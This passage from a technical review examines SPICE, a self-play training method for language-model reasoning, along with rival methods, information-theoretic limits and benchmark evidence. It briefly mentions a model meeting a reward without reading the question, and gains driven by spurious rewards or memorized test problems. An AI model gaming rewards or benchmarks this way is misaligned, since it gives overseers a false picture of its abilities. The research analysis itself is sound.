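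The interpreter also limits the method, because it can check only tasks that a program can express. Zhao's team restricted these further to programs that return the same output every time, which the system tests by running each one twice. The interpreter cannot verify when a treaty came into force or why a bridge failed. SPICE correctly says that this confines the training tasks to code, but the benefits extended to mathematics. The average score of the seven-billion-parameter model specialized for programming rose from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematical tests, without training on any of them.

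Critics have also said that Absolute Zero produces trivial tasks. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) write that Zhao's team observed the question writer tending toward problems like f(x) = x, in which a program returns its input unchanged. In the main account of Absolute Zero, however, that function is the single example that the researchers supplied to start the process. They describe the later tasks as diverse, with examples that include manipulating text and calculating the area of a triangle. The reward should also discourage trivial tasks, because the question writer earns nothing for a problem that the solver always gets right.

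To keep its tasks varied, Absolute Zero shows the question writer some of its earlier tasks and asks for something different. When Zhao and colleagues replaced these examples with a fixed prompt, the average score on mathematical tests fell by about five points, which they tentatively attributed to less variety. Leaving the question writer untrained lowered the overall average by only 1.4 points. Even with perfect answers, a system of this kind may need something to push it toward new problems.

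### Two papers that report gains

The other two papers that SPICE cites give its claim less support. In Self-Questioning Language Models, a person supplies a topic, such as algebra word problems. One role writes questions about the topic and earns a reward when they are neither too easy nor too hard. The other role learns from majority votes. Chen and colleagues tested the method on three-digit multiplication, algebra and competitive programming, and their main finding is that models improve without any curated training data. SPICE says that the system is limited in domain because it generates coding tasks, but two of the three subjects tested are mathematical.

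In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta to follow instructions by having it play a competitive game against itself. The model improved and, they reported, did better than versions trained on existing data. A later version of the abstract adds tests in mathematics and coding. It still reports improvement from self-play alone but drops the claim that self-play beats training on data. Because instructions can have many acceptable responses, this work provides little evidence about false reference answers.

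*R-Diverse* (2026) shares SPICE's pessimistic view of the literature. It also cites Language Self-Play as part of the evidence for a general pattern in which early gains level off or reverse after a few iterations. But Language Self-Play's main result is an improvement, so it is weak evidence that failure is inevitable.

### Attempts to keep the loop closed

Several teams have since tried to repair ungrounded self-play without adding documents. *OCNR*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, attributes the decline to the question writer drifting toward a narrow set of familiar problems over successive iterations. Its remedy is a novelty reward based on a detector trained on the questions used so far. This would address repetition across batches, which R-Zero's penalty misses because it compares questions only within a batch.

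Other proposals change the models' roles or the training signal. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) keeps R-Zero's reward for questions the solver is uncertain about and adds one for questions on which several variants of the solver disagree. This could help with habitual mistakes, provided the variants don't all make the same ones. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the question writer and the solver. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) stops training the question writer but still produces labels by combining the solver's own responses.

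These methods are based on the view that the decline is a fault in particular designs, and the older results are consistent with that. Absolute Zero's larger models and the largest version of R-Zero had not stalled when their training ended. The recorded failures come from small models, mostly in mathematics, and the worst resulted from a reward that a model could satisfy without reading the question. This evidence is too weak to justify the word "inevitably". If a novelty reward can keep a closed loop improving, then a corpus may help mainly by supplying new subjects, and the accuracy of the reference answers may matter less than SPICE assumes.

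## What theory says about self-generated training

SPICE rests on two theoretical arguments. The first is that a model training only on its own output gains no outside information and must eventually stall, which is why SPICE uses a corpus. The second is that a model learns most from questions it answers correctly half the time, which is why SPICE rewards the Challenger for writing such questions. The mathematics in both arguments is sound, but it isn't enough to prove either conclusion.

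### A loop with nothing coming in

The closed-loop argument uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. If a model's parameters determine which of four equally likely answers is true, they contain two bits of information about the answer, and if they give no indication, they contain zero.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) and *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) prove the result in much the same way. Let X be the truth about some task, M₁ the model's parameters before a round of training, and M₂ its parameters afterward.

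1. At the start of the round, everything the system holds about X is in M₁.
2. The model writes questions and answers using only M₁ and random sampling, and the random choices have no connection with X.
3. Training computes M₂ from M₁ and that material alone.
4. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no computation on a source can increase what it reveals about something else.

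The new parameters M₂ therefore cannot hold more information about the truth X than the old parameters M₁ did: I(X; M₂) ≤ I(X; M₁). For example, a model that sometimes answers that Mars has two moons and sometimes three cannot learn which number is right by retraining on its answers to its own questions, however many times it repeats the process.

Hanyu Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether responses met a user's requirements, which it had to infer for itself, and then repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. It accepted fewer responses each time until it rejected nearly all of them, although the responses stayed the same. The theorem is consistent with this drift but doesn't imply it, since a judge that never changed would also satisfy the inequality.

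The limit loosens when training also uses a signal S from outside the loop. The inequality becomes I(X; M₂) ≤ I(X; M₁) + I(X; S | M₁), where the last term is the information about X that S adds to what is already in M₁. In SPICE, S is the document. Many documents may add little, because base models have already trained on much of the web's text.

The signal also has to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues point out that a judge that changes along with the model it grades effectively returns training to a closed loop. SPICE's documents never change, but the Challenger does, so a reference answer the Challenger calculates is only partly an outside signal.

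### Better use of what the model holds

A model can improve without gaining information, so a closed loop doesn't have to stall just because it adds none. R-Zero's early gains came from training the solver toward its own majority votes. The votes drew only on information already in the model, but training on them raised its score by making it more likely to give the right answer on a single attempt.

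*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) acknowledges that more computation can improve access to information within the ceiling, although its subtitle says self-improvement is "not near" without a different kind of system.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of this kind of gain. Its example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing itself, starting from only the rules. The rules fit into a short program, so by classical measures of information the trained network contains almost nothing beyond them. Those measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out perfect play from the rules. A real network can't do that, so a good strategy is new information to it even though the rules imply it.

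Wei Liu and colleagues, a separate group from Bo Liu's SPICE team, apply this theory to self-play in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They ask how briefly a learner with limited parameters and computation could describe the data a loop produces. The description has two parts: a model of the patterns in the data, and whatever the model still fails to predict. The learner chooses the model P that minimizes

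|P| + E[log 1/P(data)],

where |P| is the length of the model's own description and the other term is the average cost of the remaining surprises. They treat |P|, which Finzi's team calls epiplexity, as the "learnable information". A page of zeros has almost none, because there is nothing to work out. A page of random digits has almost none either, because no pattern shortens it. Worked problems about tanks and flow rates contain more, since a method learned from some of them helps to predict the rest.

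This also gives the ICML team a reply to the complaint about information symmetry. When a problem is easy to write but hard to solve, training can turn some of the solver's work into a reusable method, if the problem has a pattern the solver can learn.

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argues that a closed system can master any skill if it has informative and well-aimed feedback, broad enough experience, and sufficient capacity. The two problems that the SPICE paper identifies in ungrounded self-play fit this account, since false reference answers corrupt the feedback and repetitive questions narrow the experience. On this account, a better closed system might fix both.

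*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) found a stricter limit on self-training. Its training loop used an exact interpreter for a small language of text transformations, and the model improved over successive rounds. But with enough attempts at each problem, the base model outperformed the trained one. Training had made rare solutions more common but did not enable the model to find new ones.

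### Three conditions, and how SPICE measures up

Wei Liu and colleagues propose three conditions for a self-training loop to keep producing learnable information. The first, asymmetric co-evolution, relies on the fact that writing or checking a problem is often easier than solving it. A model can therefore train a solver somewhat better than itself, if the solver's progress feeds back into the writing and checking. SPICE largely meets this condition because both roles share parameters and the Challenger's reward depends on the Reasoner's pass rate. However, the ICML team considers a 50% pass-rate target only a partial answer and warns that training with several rewards is often unstable.

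They also ask for capacity growth, meaning more parameters or more computation per answer as the questions become richer. SPICE does not meet this condition, because its models keep the same number of parameters throughout training and the recipe includes no planned increase in computation. A fixed size does not necessarily stop improvement quickly, though. Absolute Zero's larger models, which were also fixed in size, were still improving when their training ended.

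The last condition, proactive information seeking, requires the system to look for outside material that suits its current weaknesses. SPICE meets half of this condition. It uses outside text, but it draws documents at random from a fixed set of 20,000, so a document about a subject the Reasoner has mastered is as likely to come up as any other.

The ICML paper is inconsistent about SPICE. One passage cites it as evidence that even a static document can yield progressively richer questions. Another lists it among systems whose sampling from a fixed corpus "reduces to finetuning on the corpus". The second description is too dismissive, because SPICE rewards the Reasoner for working out answers, not for reproducing documents.

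### The coding experiments

The ICML team ran two small experiments on Absolute Zero's coding tasks, in which the solver must find a program's output (deduction), its input (abduction) or the program itself (induction). To estimate learnable information, they trained a model on the tasks and added up how much worse it predicted each token when first seeing it than after training. A large total means that the model learned a lot from the tasks.

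In one experiment, three models wrote tasks, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters were trained to solve them. Tasks written by stronger models contained more learnable information, and induction tasks contained far more than the other two types. As the solvers got larger, the amount of learnable information first rose and then fell. Wei Liu's team suggests that the largest solvers memorized the tasks instead of finding patterns. If so, using a larger solver helps only while the tasks also become richer.

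In the other experiment, a three-billion-parameter model went through nine iterations of self-play. The table gives the learnable information in the model's tasks, in thousands of bits.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Induction | 76 | 77 | 459 | 460 | 77 | 77 | 462 | 77 | 474 |
| Abduction | 49 | 49 | 49 | 163 | 50 | 178 | 181 | 183 | 49 |
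| Deduction | 146 | 156 | 149 | 157 | 45 | 45 | 152 | 152 | 160 |

The team concludes that rewards alone do not produce a steady increase, and these figures do not show one. But the figures for each type of task jump between two levels, which would be an odd way for the tasks' content to change. The measurement method may cause the jumps. It trains for several passes through the data and reports the total from whichever pass gives the shortest overall description, so a switch from one pass to another could produce a large jump even when the tasks are nearly identical.

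On abduction tasks, the solver's reward rose from 0.147 to 0.941 while the question writer's fell from −0.152 to −0.458, although the paper describes rewards as rising for all three task types. The question writer was probably falling behind and producing tasks that had become too easy, which co-evolution should prevent. The team also reports that the solver's ability declined, but its rewards rose on every type of task. Only a test with fixed questions could settle whether its ability declined.

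Neither experiment tests whether adding one of the three conditions makes a loop last longer, so the conditions remain proposals. The team cautions that the measure is new and that learnable information may not be useful for any particular task.

Wang and colleagues followed a longer loop, running R-Zero's procedure for 15 rounds on a four-billion-parameter model. They used a different measure, testing how poorly a small language model trained on one round's text predicted the next round's. By this measure, new material ran out at round 3. Accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15, while the average number of distinct correct solutions among eight attempts fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

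According to the paper's implementation details, this loop marked answers against the true ones. It therefore wasn't closed, and the closed-loop proof doesn't apply to it, even though the decline looks like the stall that the proof predicts. A lack of outside information can't be the whole explanation. The training recipe may have contributed, since its learning rate was ten times SPICE's, and Shafayat's team saw a model keep improving when it trained on true answers.

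### Why one half

The argument for a 50% pass rate begins with the advantages that drive the Reasoner's updates. If the Reasoner answers a question correctly with probability p, a correct answer has an advantage of 1 − p and a wrong one has −p. The average squared advantage is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p),

which is greatest when p is one half. SPICE uses the average of eight sampled answers in place of the true p, which makes every value one eighth smaller but leaves the peak where it is.

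*Prompt replay* (2026) connects this quantity to learning. The gradient is the direction and strength of the change that training makes to the parameters. For a small update, the expected improvement is proportional to the gradient's squared size, which has an upper limit proportional to p(1 − p).

Sampling adds a practical reason to avoid extremes, since a question teaches the Reasoner nothing when all its answers get the same mark. By the formula in *CoScale-RL* (2026), N answers give a usable signal with probability 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ. With SPICE's eight answers, the figures are as follows:

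| Pass rate | Average squared signal | Chance that all eight agree |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.188 | 10% |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 43% |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 66% |

Hard questions are therefore at a disadvantage partly because the sample is small. With 32 answers, a question with a pass rate of 0.1 would have about a 3% chance of giving no signal, down from 43%.

A strong training signal does not necessarily lead to useful learning. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for training like SPICE's, the update from a question with pass rate p is proportional to p(1 − p) multiplied by the difference between two directions: the average change that makes the question's correct answers more likely, and the average change that makes its wrong answers more likely. The pass rate determines only the first factor, so two questions with a pass rate of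 one half can push the model in entirely different directions, one of which may be useless.

In their experiments on competitive programming, harder problems gave more informative but noisier updates. They recommend focusing on hard problems early in training and medium ones later, so a pass rate of one half is not always the best target. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identifies questions that the model sometimes answered correctly during training, which gave it a signal to learn from, but whose pass rates still stayed below 10%.

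Direct tests of a 0.5 target success rate have given conflicting results. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) found that it worked better than 0.3 or 0.7 on an arithmetic task. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), rewarding Absolute Zero's question writer based on the same target lowered accuracy by 2%.

### What a pass rate cannot detect

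In slides for their ICML paper, Wei Liu and colleagues explain SPICE's target in terms of learnable information, saying that a question that is too easy contains no new structure and one that is too hard is just noise to the model. But noise can also have a middling pass rate, since a model guessing the results of coin tosses would be right about half the time.

The month in which an engineer replaced the tank's drain valve cannot be worked out by reasoning, yet a four-option question about it earns the Challenger about 0.68 on average if the Reasoner guesses blindly. If the Reasoner can rule out two of the months and then guesses, the pass rate is one half, and the question earns as much as an ideal reasoning problem. No reward based only on the pass rate can distinguish useful questions from ones the Reasoner can only guess at, because eight guesses and eight honest attempts with the same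 chance of success produce the same distribution of marks.

The two arguments for SPICE conflict here. The correct month gives the model up to two bits of information it did not have, which a closed loop cannot supply. But an answer that the Reasoner can work out from its own knowledge, as the Challenger's prompt requires, adds no information in this sense. So if SPICE improves reasoning as its designers intend, much of the benefit probably comes from better use of the knowledge the model already has, with the documents supplying topics and starting facts.

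Ambiguous questions cause a different problem. The answer to "How long does the inlet take to fill the tank?" is 40 minutes if the drain is closed and 120 if it is open. If the Reasoner chooses each reading half the time, the Challenger gets a full reward, and training then teaches the Reasoner to guess which reading the Challenger used. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that standard measures of a model's uncertainty, even in combination, do not distinguish an ambiguous question from a gap in the model's knowledge. A separate ambiguity classifier did help, which suggests that SPICE would need a similar check outside its reward.

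A false reference answer does the most damage when the Reasoner makes the same mistake half the time, as it might with 24 minutes for the tank. The training signal is then strongest, and it reinforces the mistake. If the Reasoner never gives the false answer, the pass rate is zero and the Reasoner learns nothing from the question. Among questions with false answers, the reward therefore favors those whose answers match the Reasoner's habitual errors. Since one model plays both roles, such matches may be fairly common.

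*CasePlay* tested how much this matters in medicine. It used questions that SPICE had generated from case reports, keeping only those with a measured pass rate of exactly 50%. On a rubric for the use of clues, depth of reasoning and quality of the answer options, 31.3% of these questions scored 0.6 or less. Training on a random selection of them raised average accuracy on medical and scientific tests from 63.1% to 63.5% and made the model's responses about a fifth shorter. Training on an equally large selection without the low-scoring questions raised accuracy to 64.3% and made responses longer. The differences are small, but difficulty can't explain them, because every question had the pass rate that SPICE treats as ideal.

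*CompassPlay* (2026) instead rewards the question writer for the direction in which a task changes the solver. This accounts for what the pass rate leaves out, but the system then needs some reference to determine which direction is an improvement.

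## The benchmark comparison

The main evidence for SPICE is a comparison of test scores. Liu's team trained each of four base models in four ways, then gave the trained and untrained models the same eleven tests. SPICE had the highest average score for all four base models. This is reasonable evidence that SPICE beats the other methods tested, but weaker evidence of how much the models' reasoning improved, because an untrained model can lose many marks for mistakes that have little to do with reasoning.

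### The tests and the rivals

Seven of the tests are mathematical. GSM8K has school word problems, and MATH-500 has 500 competition problems. AMC and AIME are successive rounds of an American high-school competition, and the researchers used both the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. OlympiadBench is harder still, and Minerva Math has quantitative questions from university science courses.

The other four test general reasoning. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four options, written to be hard to answer with a web search. *SuperGPQA* (2025) has graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, with up to ten options per question, and BBEH (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) is a mix of difficult reasoning tasks.

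Every test was "zero-shot", meaning the prompt contained no worked examples. On nine of the tests, each model answered each question once, with random sampling switched off. Each year's AIME test has only 30 questions (two papers of 15), so the researchers averaged the scores from 32 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether mathematical answers were equivalent to the correct ones, and a program looked for the letter the model had chosen on multiple-choice questions.

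The researchers compared SPICE with three other training methods. In R-Zero, the solver learns from its own majority votes. Absolute Zero uses a Python interpreter to check programming puzzles. In the third, Strong Challenger, a fixed model with 32 billion parameters wrote questions from the same 20,000 documents, and only the Reasoner learned.

The training recipes differed in more than the source of the questions. SPICE and the fixed-writer condition used DrGRPO with eight answers to each question, R-Zero used GRPO with five, and Absolute Zero used REINFORCE++ with one. Three of the methods ran for 640 iterations. R-Zero's iterations were much longer, and its performance deteriorated after five, so the researchers reported its best result, which if anything favors R-Zero. A difference between two scores therefore can't be credited to the documents alone.

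Two useful comparisons are missing. One is ordinary RLVR on human-written problems, which SPICE is supposed to make unnecessary. The other is training on the questions that the NaturalReasoning project had already generated from half of SPICE's documents, which would show whether a model gains anything from writing its own.

### The averages

The table gives the average over all eleven tests, in percent. The numbers in the models' names are their parameters in billions.

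| Base model | Untrained | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed 32B writer | SPICE | Lead over best rival |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 | 2.2 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 | 3.5 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 | 2.5 |

SPICE raised the untrained models' scores by 5.7 to 11.9 points, but its lead over the best rival was at most 3.5 points. The best rival was the fixed writer on Qwen3-4B, R-Zero on OctoThinker-8B, and Absolute Zero on the other two models.

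Liu's project page, *SPICE*, gives the headline gains as 8.9% in mathematics and 9.8% in general reasoning. These are percentage points, averaged over the four base models. For example, a rise from 35.8 to 44.9 is 9.1 points, but a relative increase of about 25%. Recalculating from the rounded scores gives 9.0 points in mathematics and 9.8 in general reasoning, close to the headline figures.

In general reasoning, the Qwen models gained about 6 points and the OctoThinker models about 13, so the headline average of 9.8 does not describe either model family well. The OctoThinker gain is also harder to interpret than the Qwen gain.

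None of these models is strong by current standards. The best SPICE scores are 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond and 35.7% on SuperGPQA, roughly half of what large models in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) had reached on GPQA and SuperGPQA by late 2025. The frontier models of December 2026 are stronger still.

### The larger question writer

SPICE beat the fixed writer, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, on every base model, by 1.9 points on Qwen3-4B, 3.1 on Qwen3-8B and 4.2 on each of the two OctoThinker models. The fixed writer lost even though it has four to ten times as many parameters as the models trained on its questions and its developers had already trained it to follow instructions. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists the 32B model at 54.6% on GPQA and 43.2% on SuperGPQA, well above anything the smaller models reached.

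Liu's explanation in *SPICE* is that a strong fixed generator helps but cannot adapt to the Reasoner, so it writes the same kind of question at the end of training as at the beginning, when the Reasoner was much weaker.

That is plausible, but the comparison changes other things as well. In SPICE, the model that answers the questions also trains on writing them, which might help it reason. The small model doesn't get that practice when the writer is fixed. A cheaper alternative would be to have the large model write many questions and keep only those that the current Reasoner answers correctly about half the time. If that closed the gap, anyone with a larger model available would have little reason to train a Challenger.

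The result is also relevant to hallucination amplification. A model of this size probably makes fewer mistakes in its reference answers than a four-billion-parameter Challenger, although the researchers did not measure this. If so, more accurate reference answers were not enough to win the comparison.

Using documents also did not guarantee an advantage over self-play without them. On both eight-billion-parameter models, the fixed writer's average was below those of R-Zero and Absolute Zero, neither of which used documents. Its weak point was mathematics. On Qwen3-8B, it averaged 50.3 on the seven mathematical tests, compared with 52.3 for R-Zero and 52.6 for Absolute Zero.

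The results were different on the general reasoning tests, where SPICE came first and the fixed writer second on all four base models. On Qwen3-8B they averaged 38.8 and 37.5, while R-Zero and Absolute Zero both averaged just under 36. This is the best evidence in the results that documents help outside mathematics. However, the two methods that used documents were also the only ones that could set multiple-choice questions in training, and three of the four general tests are multiple-choice.

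### Learning to answer in the right form

SPICE raised OctoThinker-3B's score on GPQA-Diamond from 3.5% to 26.8%, the largest gain that any of the four models made on a general reasoning test. But random guessing would score about 25%. The trained model answered 53 of the 198 questions correctly. Guessing would get 49 or 50 right on average, and chance would often move that by six in either direction. The score is therefore no evidence that the trained model knows any of the answers, though it may know some.

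The untrained model scored much worse than guessing would, which ignorance alone can't explain. Most of its responses probably contained no letter that the marking program could read, so much of the gain could come from learning to end its responses with one of the four letters.

Other results for the same model support this reading. OctoThinker models are versions of Meta's Llama trained further on more than 200 billion tokens, with an emphasis on mathematics. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports tests of the three-billion-parameter version with worked examples in the prompt, which show a model how to set out its answer. It scored 49.7% on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, an easier four-option test, so it could choose among four options before SPICE training. On GSM8K, it scored 64.4% with eight worked examples, compared with 44.3% in the SPICE team's zero-shot test.

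R-Zero trains models on math problems without answer options. OctoThinker-3B scored 6.6% on GPQA-Diamond after R-Zero training and 25.3% after training with the fixed writer. Absolute Zero reached 19.2% without any multiple-choice practice, so such practice isn't the only way to raise the score. When Li and colleagues re-ran the comparison for WIST, the untrained model scored 2.0%, R-Zero 20.9% and SPICE 23.7%, all below the score expected from random guessing.

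If the untrained model had guessed at random on GPQA-Diamond, its overall average would have been about two points higher, and SPICE's gain would have been 8.5 points instead of 10.5. The effect also widens SPICE's lead over R-Zero on this model, with GPQA-Diamond accounting for 1.8 of the 4.9 points.

Format can't account for all of the gains. OctoThinker-3B nearly doubled its score on MMLU-Pro, from 14.9% to 28.9%, where guessing would score only a little over 10%. OctoThinker-8B reached 31.8% on GPQA-Diamond, which a model would be unlikely to reach by guessing.

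The Qwen models had a sounder starting point, but they lost marks too. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which shares four tests with SPICE, tested them with worked examples.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, zero-shot | Qwen3-4B, with examples | Qwen3-4B after SPICE | Qwen3-8B, zero-shot | Qwen3-8B, with examples | Qwen3-8B after SPICE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 72.6 | 87.8 | 92.7 | 91.2 | 89.8 | 92.7 |
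| GPQA | 26.3 | 36.9 | 39.4 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 39.4 |
| SuperGPQA | 25.4 | 28.4 | 30.2 | 31.0 | 31.6 | 35.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 51.6 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 65.0 |

On GSM8K, a prompt with four examples gave Qwen3-4B three quarters of the improvement it got from SPICE. On GPQA, Qwen3-8B without SPICE training scored higher when given examples than the SPICE-trained version did without them. That comparison is loose because the developers list their test only as GPQA and may not have used the Diamond subset. Examples made almost no difference on MMLU-Pro, so SPICE's gains of about seven points there look more like real improvement.

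Replacing SPICE's starting scores with the developers' four scores would reduce the overall gain from 9.1 to about 6.6 points on Qwen3-4B, and from 5.7 to about 4.8 on Qwen3-8B. This correction is rough because worked examples can help a model reason as well as format its answer, and they might have raised the trained models' scores too. Still, it suggests that most of the improvement on the Qwen models did not come from learning the format.

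### How much depends on the measurement

Huang and colleagues tested R-Zero on the same two model families and the same seven mathematical tests, so their results show how much starting scores vary between laboratories. The table compares their averages with those from the SPICE experiments.

| Base model | Untrained, R-Zero team | Untrained, SPICE team | After R-Zero, R-Zero team | After R-Zero, SPICE team | After SPICE |
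|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 40.3 | 49.9 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 48.6 | 53.7 | 52.3 | 54.3 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 18.5 | 29.3 | 25.9 | 27.7 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 26.1 | 38.5 | 34.8 | 36.9 |

The two teams' scores for the untrained Qwen3-8B agree, but their scores for the untrained OctoThinker models differ by eight to ten points. In the SPICE experiments, OctoThinker-8B rose from 26.1 to 36.9 in mathematics, finishing only half a point above the score Huang's team recorded before any training. The teams may have used different variants of the model, since the R-Zero paper doesn't specify the "Hybrid" version that SPICE used. If the variants were the same, the choice of prompt and marking method changed the score by about as much as SPICE training did.

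R-Zero's creators also report higher scores for it than the SPICE team does. By their figures, it came within a point of SPICE on the mathematical averages of both Qwen models and scored higher than SPICE on both OctoThinker models. The claim that SPICE is better at mathematics is therefore fragile, although the two teams' absolute scores aren't directly comparable. The difference doesn't show that the SPICE team treated R-Zero unfairly, because the team gave all the methods the same tests under the same conditions, which is the right way to compare them.

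SPICE's advantage in general reasoning is more robust. On the three general tests that both teams used, SPICE's average is higher than R-Zero's own published average by 2.4 points on Qwen3-4B, 4.0 on Qwen3-8B and 7.7 on OctoThinker-3B. On OctoThinker-8B, R-Zero's is about a point higher.

Reported scores for the same model can also differ within a single project. Two versions of the R-Zero paper list the untrained Qwen3-4B model's MMLU-Pro score as 37.4% in one and 50.6% in the other. That 13-point gap is twice the improvement SPICE produced on the test.

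### Gains from rewards that carry no information

More troublingly, models have also improved in experiments where the rewards did not favor correct answers. In the best-known case, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from the generation before Qwen3, with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that the model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with the true answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes similar experiments that produced large gains by rewarding only the format of an answer, or even by rewarding incorrect answers.

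If random rewards can raise a Qwen model's score, a higher score doesn't show that the model learned anything from its training questions. SPICE's scores might go up even with false reference answers, unanswerable questions and a poorly adapted Challenger.

Researchers disagree about the reason. One explanation involves clipping, a rule in many training algorithms that limits how far a single update can change the model's probabilities. When rewards are random, clipping may strengthen the model's existing tendencies. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in a style resembling computer code, which helps it with mathematics.

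Another possible explanation is contamination, which means that the test questions were in the model's original training data. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. On a clean test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Contamination alone doesn't explain why a model that had already seen the problems didn't score well before the additional training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* argues that this training activates a shortcut to memorized solutions.

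Critics of the clipping explanation argue that the bias is too small to carry a useful signal, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve under random rewards. They attribute the gains to the strength of the model instead. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the experiments were set up differently. In one of the studies it reviews, the prompt left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. An untrained Qwen model could lose marks for that alone, and almost any further training might recover them.

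*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that a model's earlier training affects how much it gains from reinforcement learning. The researchers used random rewards to train versions of a model saved at successive stages of its original training. Early versions barely improved with either random or correct rewards, while some from mid-training, a late stage that uses selected data, reached high accuracy with random rewards. Random rewards carry no information about correctness, so the ability had to come from what the model had already learned.

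These findings apply to SPICE only indirectly, because the contamination figures are for Qwen2.5-Math and SPICE uses a newer generation of Qwen models. The OctoThinker models may be as easy as Qwen to improve with a poor signal. They descend from Llama, whose models improved little or got worse under random rewards, but they received extensive mid-training specifically to make them respond to reinforcement learning as Qwen does.

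The AIME 2025 results count in SPICE's favor. Gains from training with random rewards largely disappeared on this newer test, but SPICE raised Qwen3-4B's score from 6.7% to 19.1% and Qwen3-8B's from 12.1% to 18.2%. OctoThinker-3B stayed at 3.5%, and OctoThinker-8B rose from 0.8% to 7.4%. The exam took place only a few months before the Qwen3 models came out, so contamination is possible but unlikely.

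The best check would be to run SPICE with the same documents and questions but random rewards for the Reasoner. Without that experiment, the rival methods provide a partial control, because they also give the model practice at producing answers that a program can read and would benefit from many of the same quirks. On Qwen3-4B, even the weakest rival method gained 3.7 points. SPICE's lead of 1.9 to 3.5 points over the best rival method is therefore a more cautious estimate of the benefit specific to SPICE than its gain over the untrained model.

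### Small margins and equal scores

Liu's team reported no error bars, which are needed to judge leads of this size, and no repeated training runs. Two runs of the same method can end with different scores because they sample different documents and answers, and nobody can tell from one run whether that variation is half a point or three points.

The small size of some tests adds further uncertainty. AMC scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests the test has 40 questions. On a test of that size, a score of 57.5% has a standard error of nearly eight points. The standard error for GPQA-Diamond is about 3.5 points. These errors partly cancel in an average of eleven tests, but a few small tests can still decide a close result. Minerva Math and AIME 2025 together account for more than 60% of SPICE's lead over the fixed writer on Qwen3-4B.

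SPICE came first on all four base models, which is less likely to be luck than coming first on one. The four results aren't fully independent, though, because all the models answered the same questions and those in the same family share much of their training.

Four base models and eleven tests give 44 comparisons. The table below tallies how SPICE's score compares with the best score among the three trained rivals and the untrained model in each, with scores given to one decimal place.

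| Base model | SPICE higher | Equal | SPICE lower |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 19 | 3 |

SPICE ties with the best competing score in 19 of 44 cases. It ties with R-Zero in eight of them, Absolute Zero in five, the fixed writer in four and the untrained model in two. On Qwen3-8B, for instance, it ties with R-Zero on AMC (70.0) and Minerva Math (59.2), and with Absolute Zero on the 2024 and 2025 AIME tests (18.4 and 18.2).

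Some ties are likely on AMC, where only 41 scores are possible. Ties are less likely on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, but SPICE and R-Zero both score 37.4% on it with OctoThinker-8B. The paper does not discuss the ties, and the scores alone are not enough to identify the cause.

Most of SPICE's lead comes from doing about as well as the best rival on each test, and a smaller part comes from beating all of them. Each rival does well on some tests and poorly on others, while SPICE is rarely behind on any. A hypothetical system with the best competing score on every test would average 48.7 on Qwen3-8B, the same as SPICE, and would trail SPICE by 1.0 to 1.3 points on the other three base models. Comparing the models' individual answers would show whether methods with tied scores solved the same problems, and repeating the training runs would show whether the ties recur.

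## Which parts of SPICE matter

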